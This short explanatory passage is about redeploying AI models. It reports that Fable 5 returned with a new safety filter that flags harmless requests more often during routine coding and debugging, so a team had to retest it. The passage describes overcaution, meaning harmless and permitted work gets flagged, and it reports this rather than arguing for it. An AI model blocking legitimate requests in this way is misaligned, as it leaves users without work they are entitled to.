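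A model may also behave differently when it returns. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 came back with a new safety filter that flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so Opus 4.8 may answer more of them instead. A team that switched back on 1 July therefore needed to test Fable 5 as a new version before letting it approve anything.
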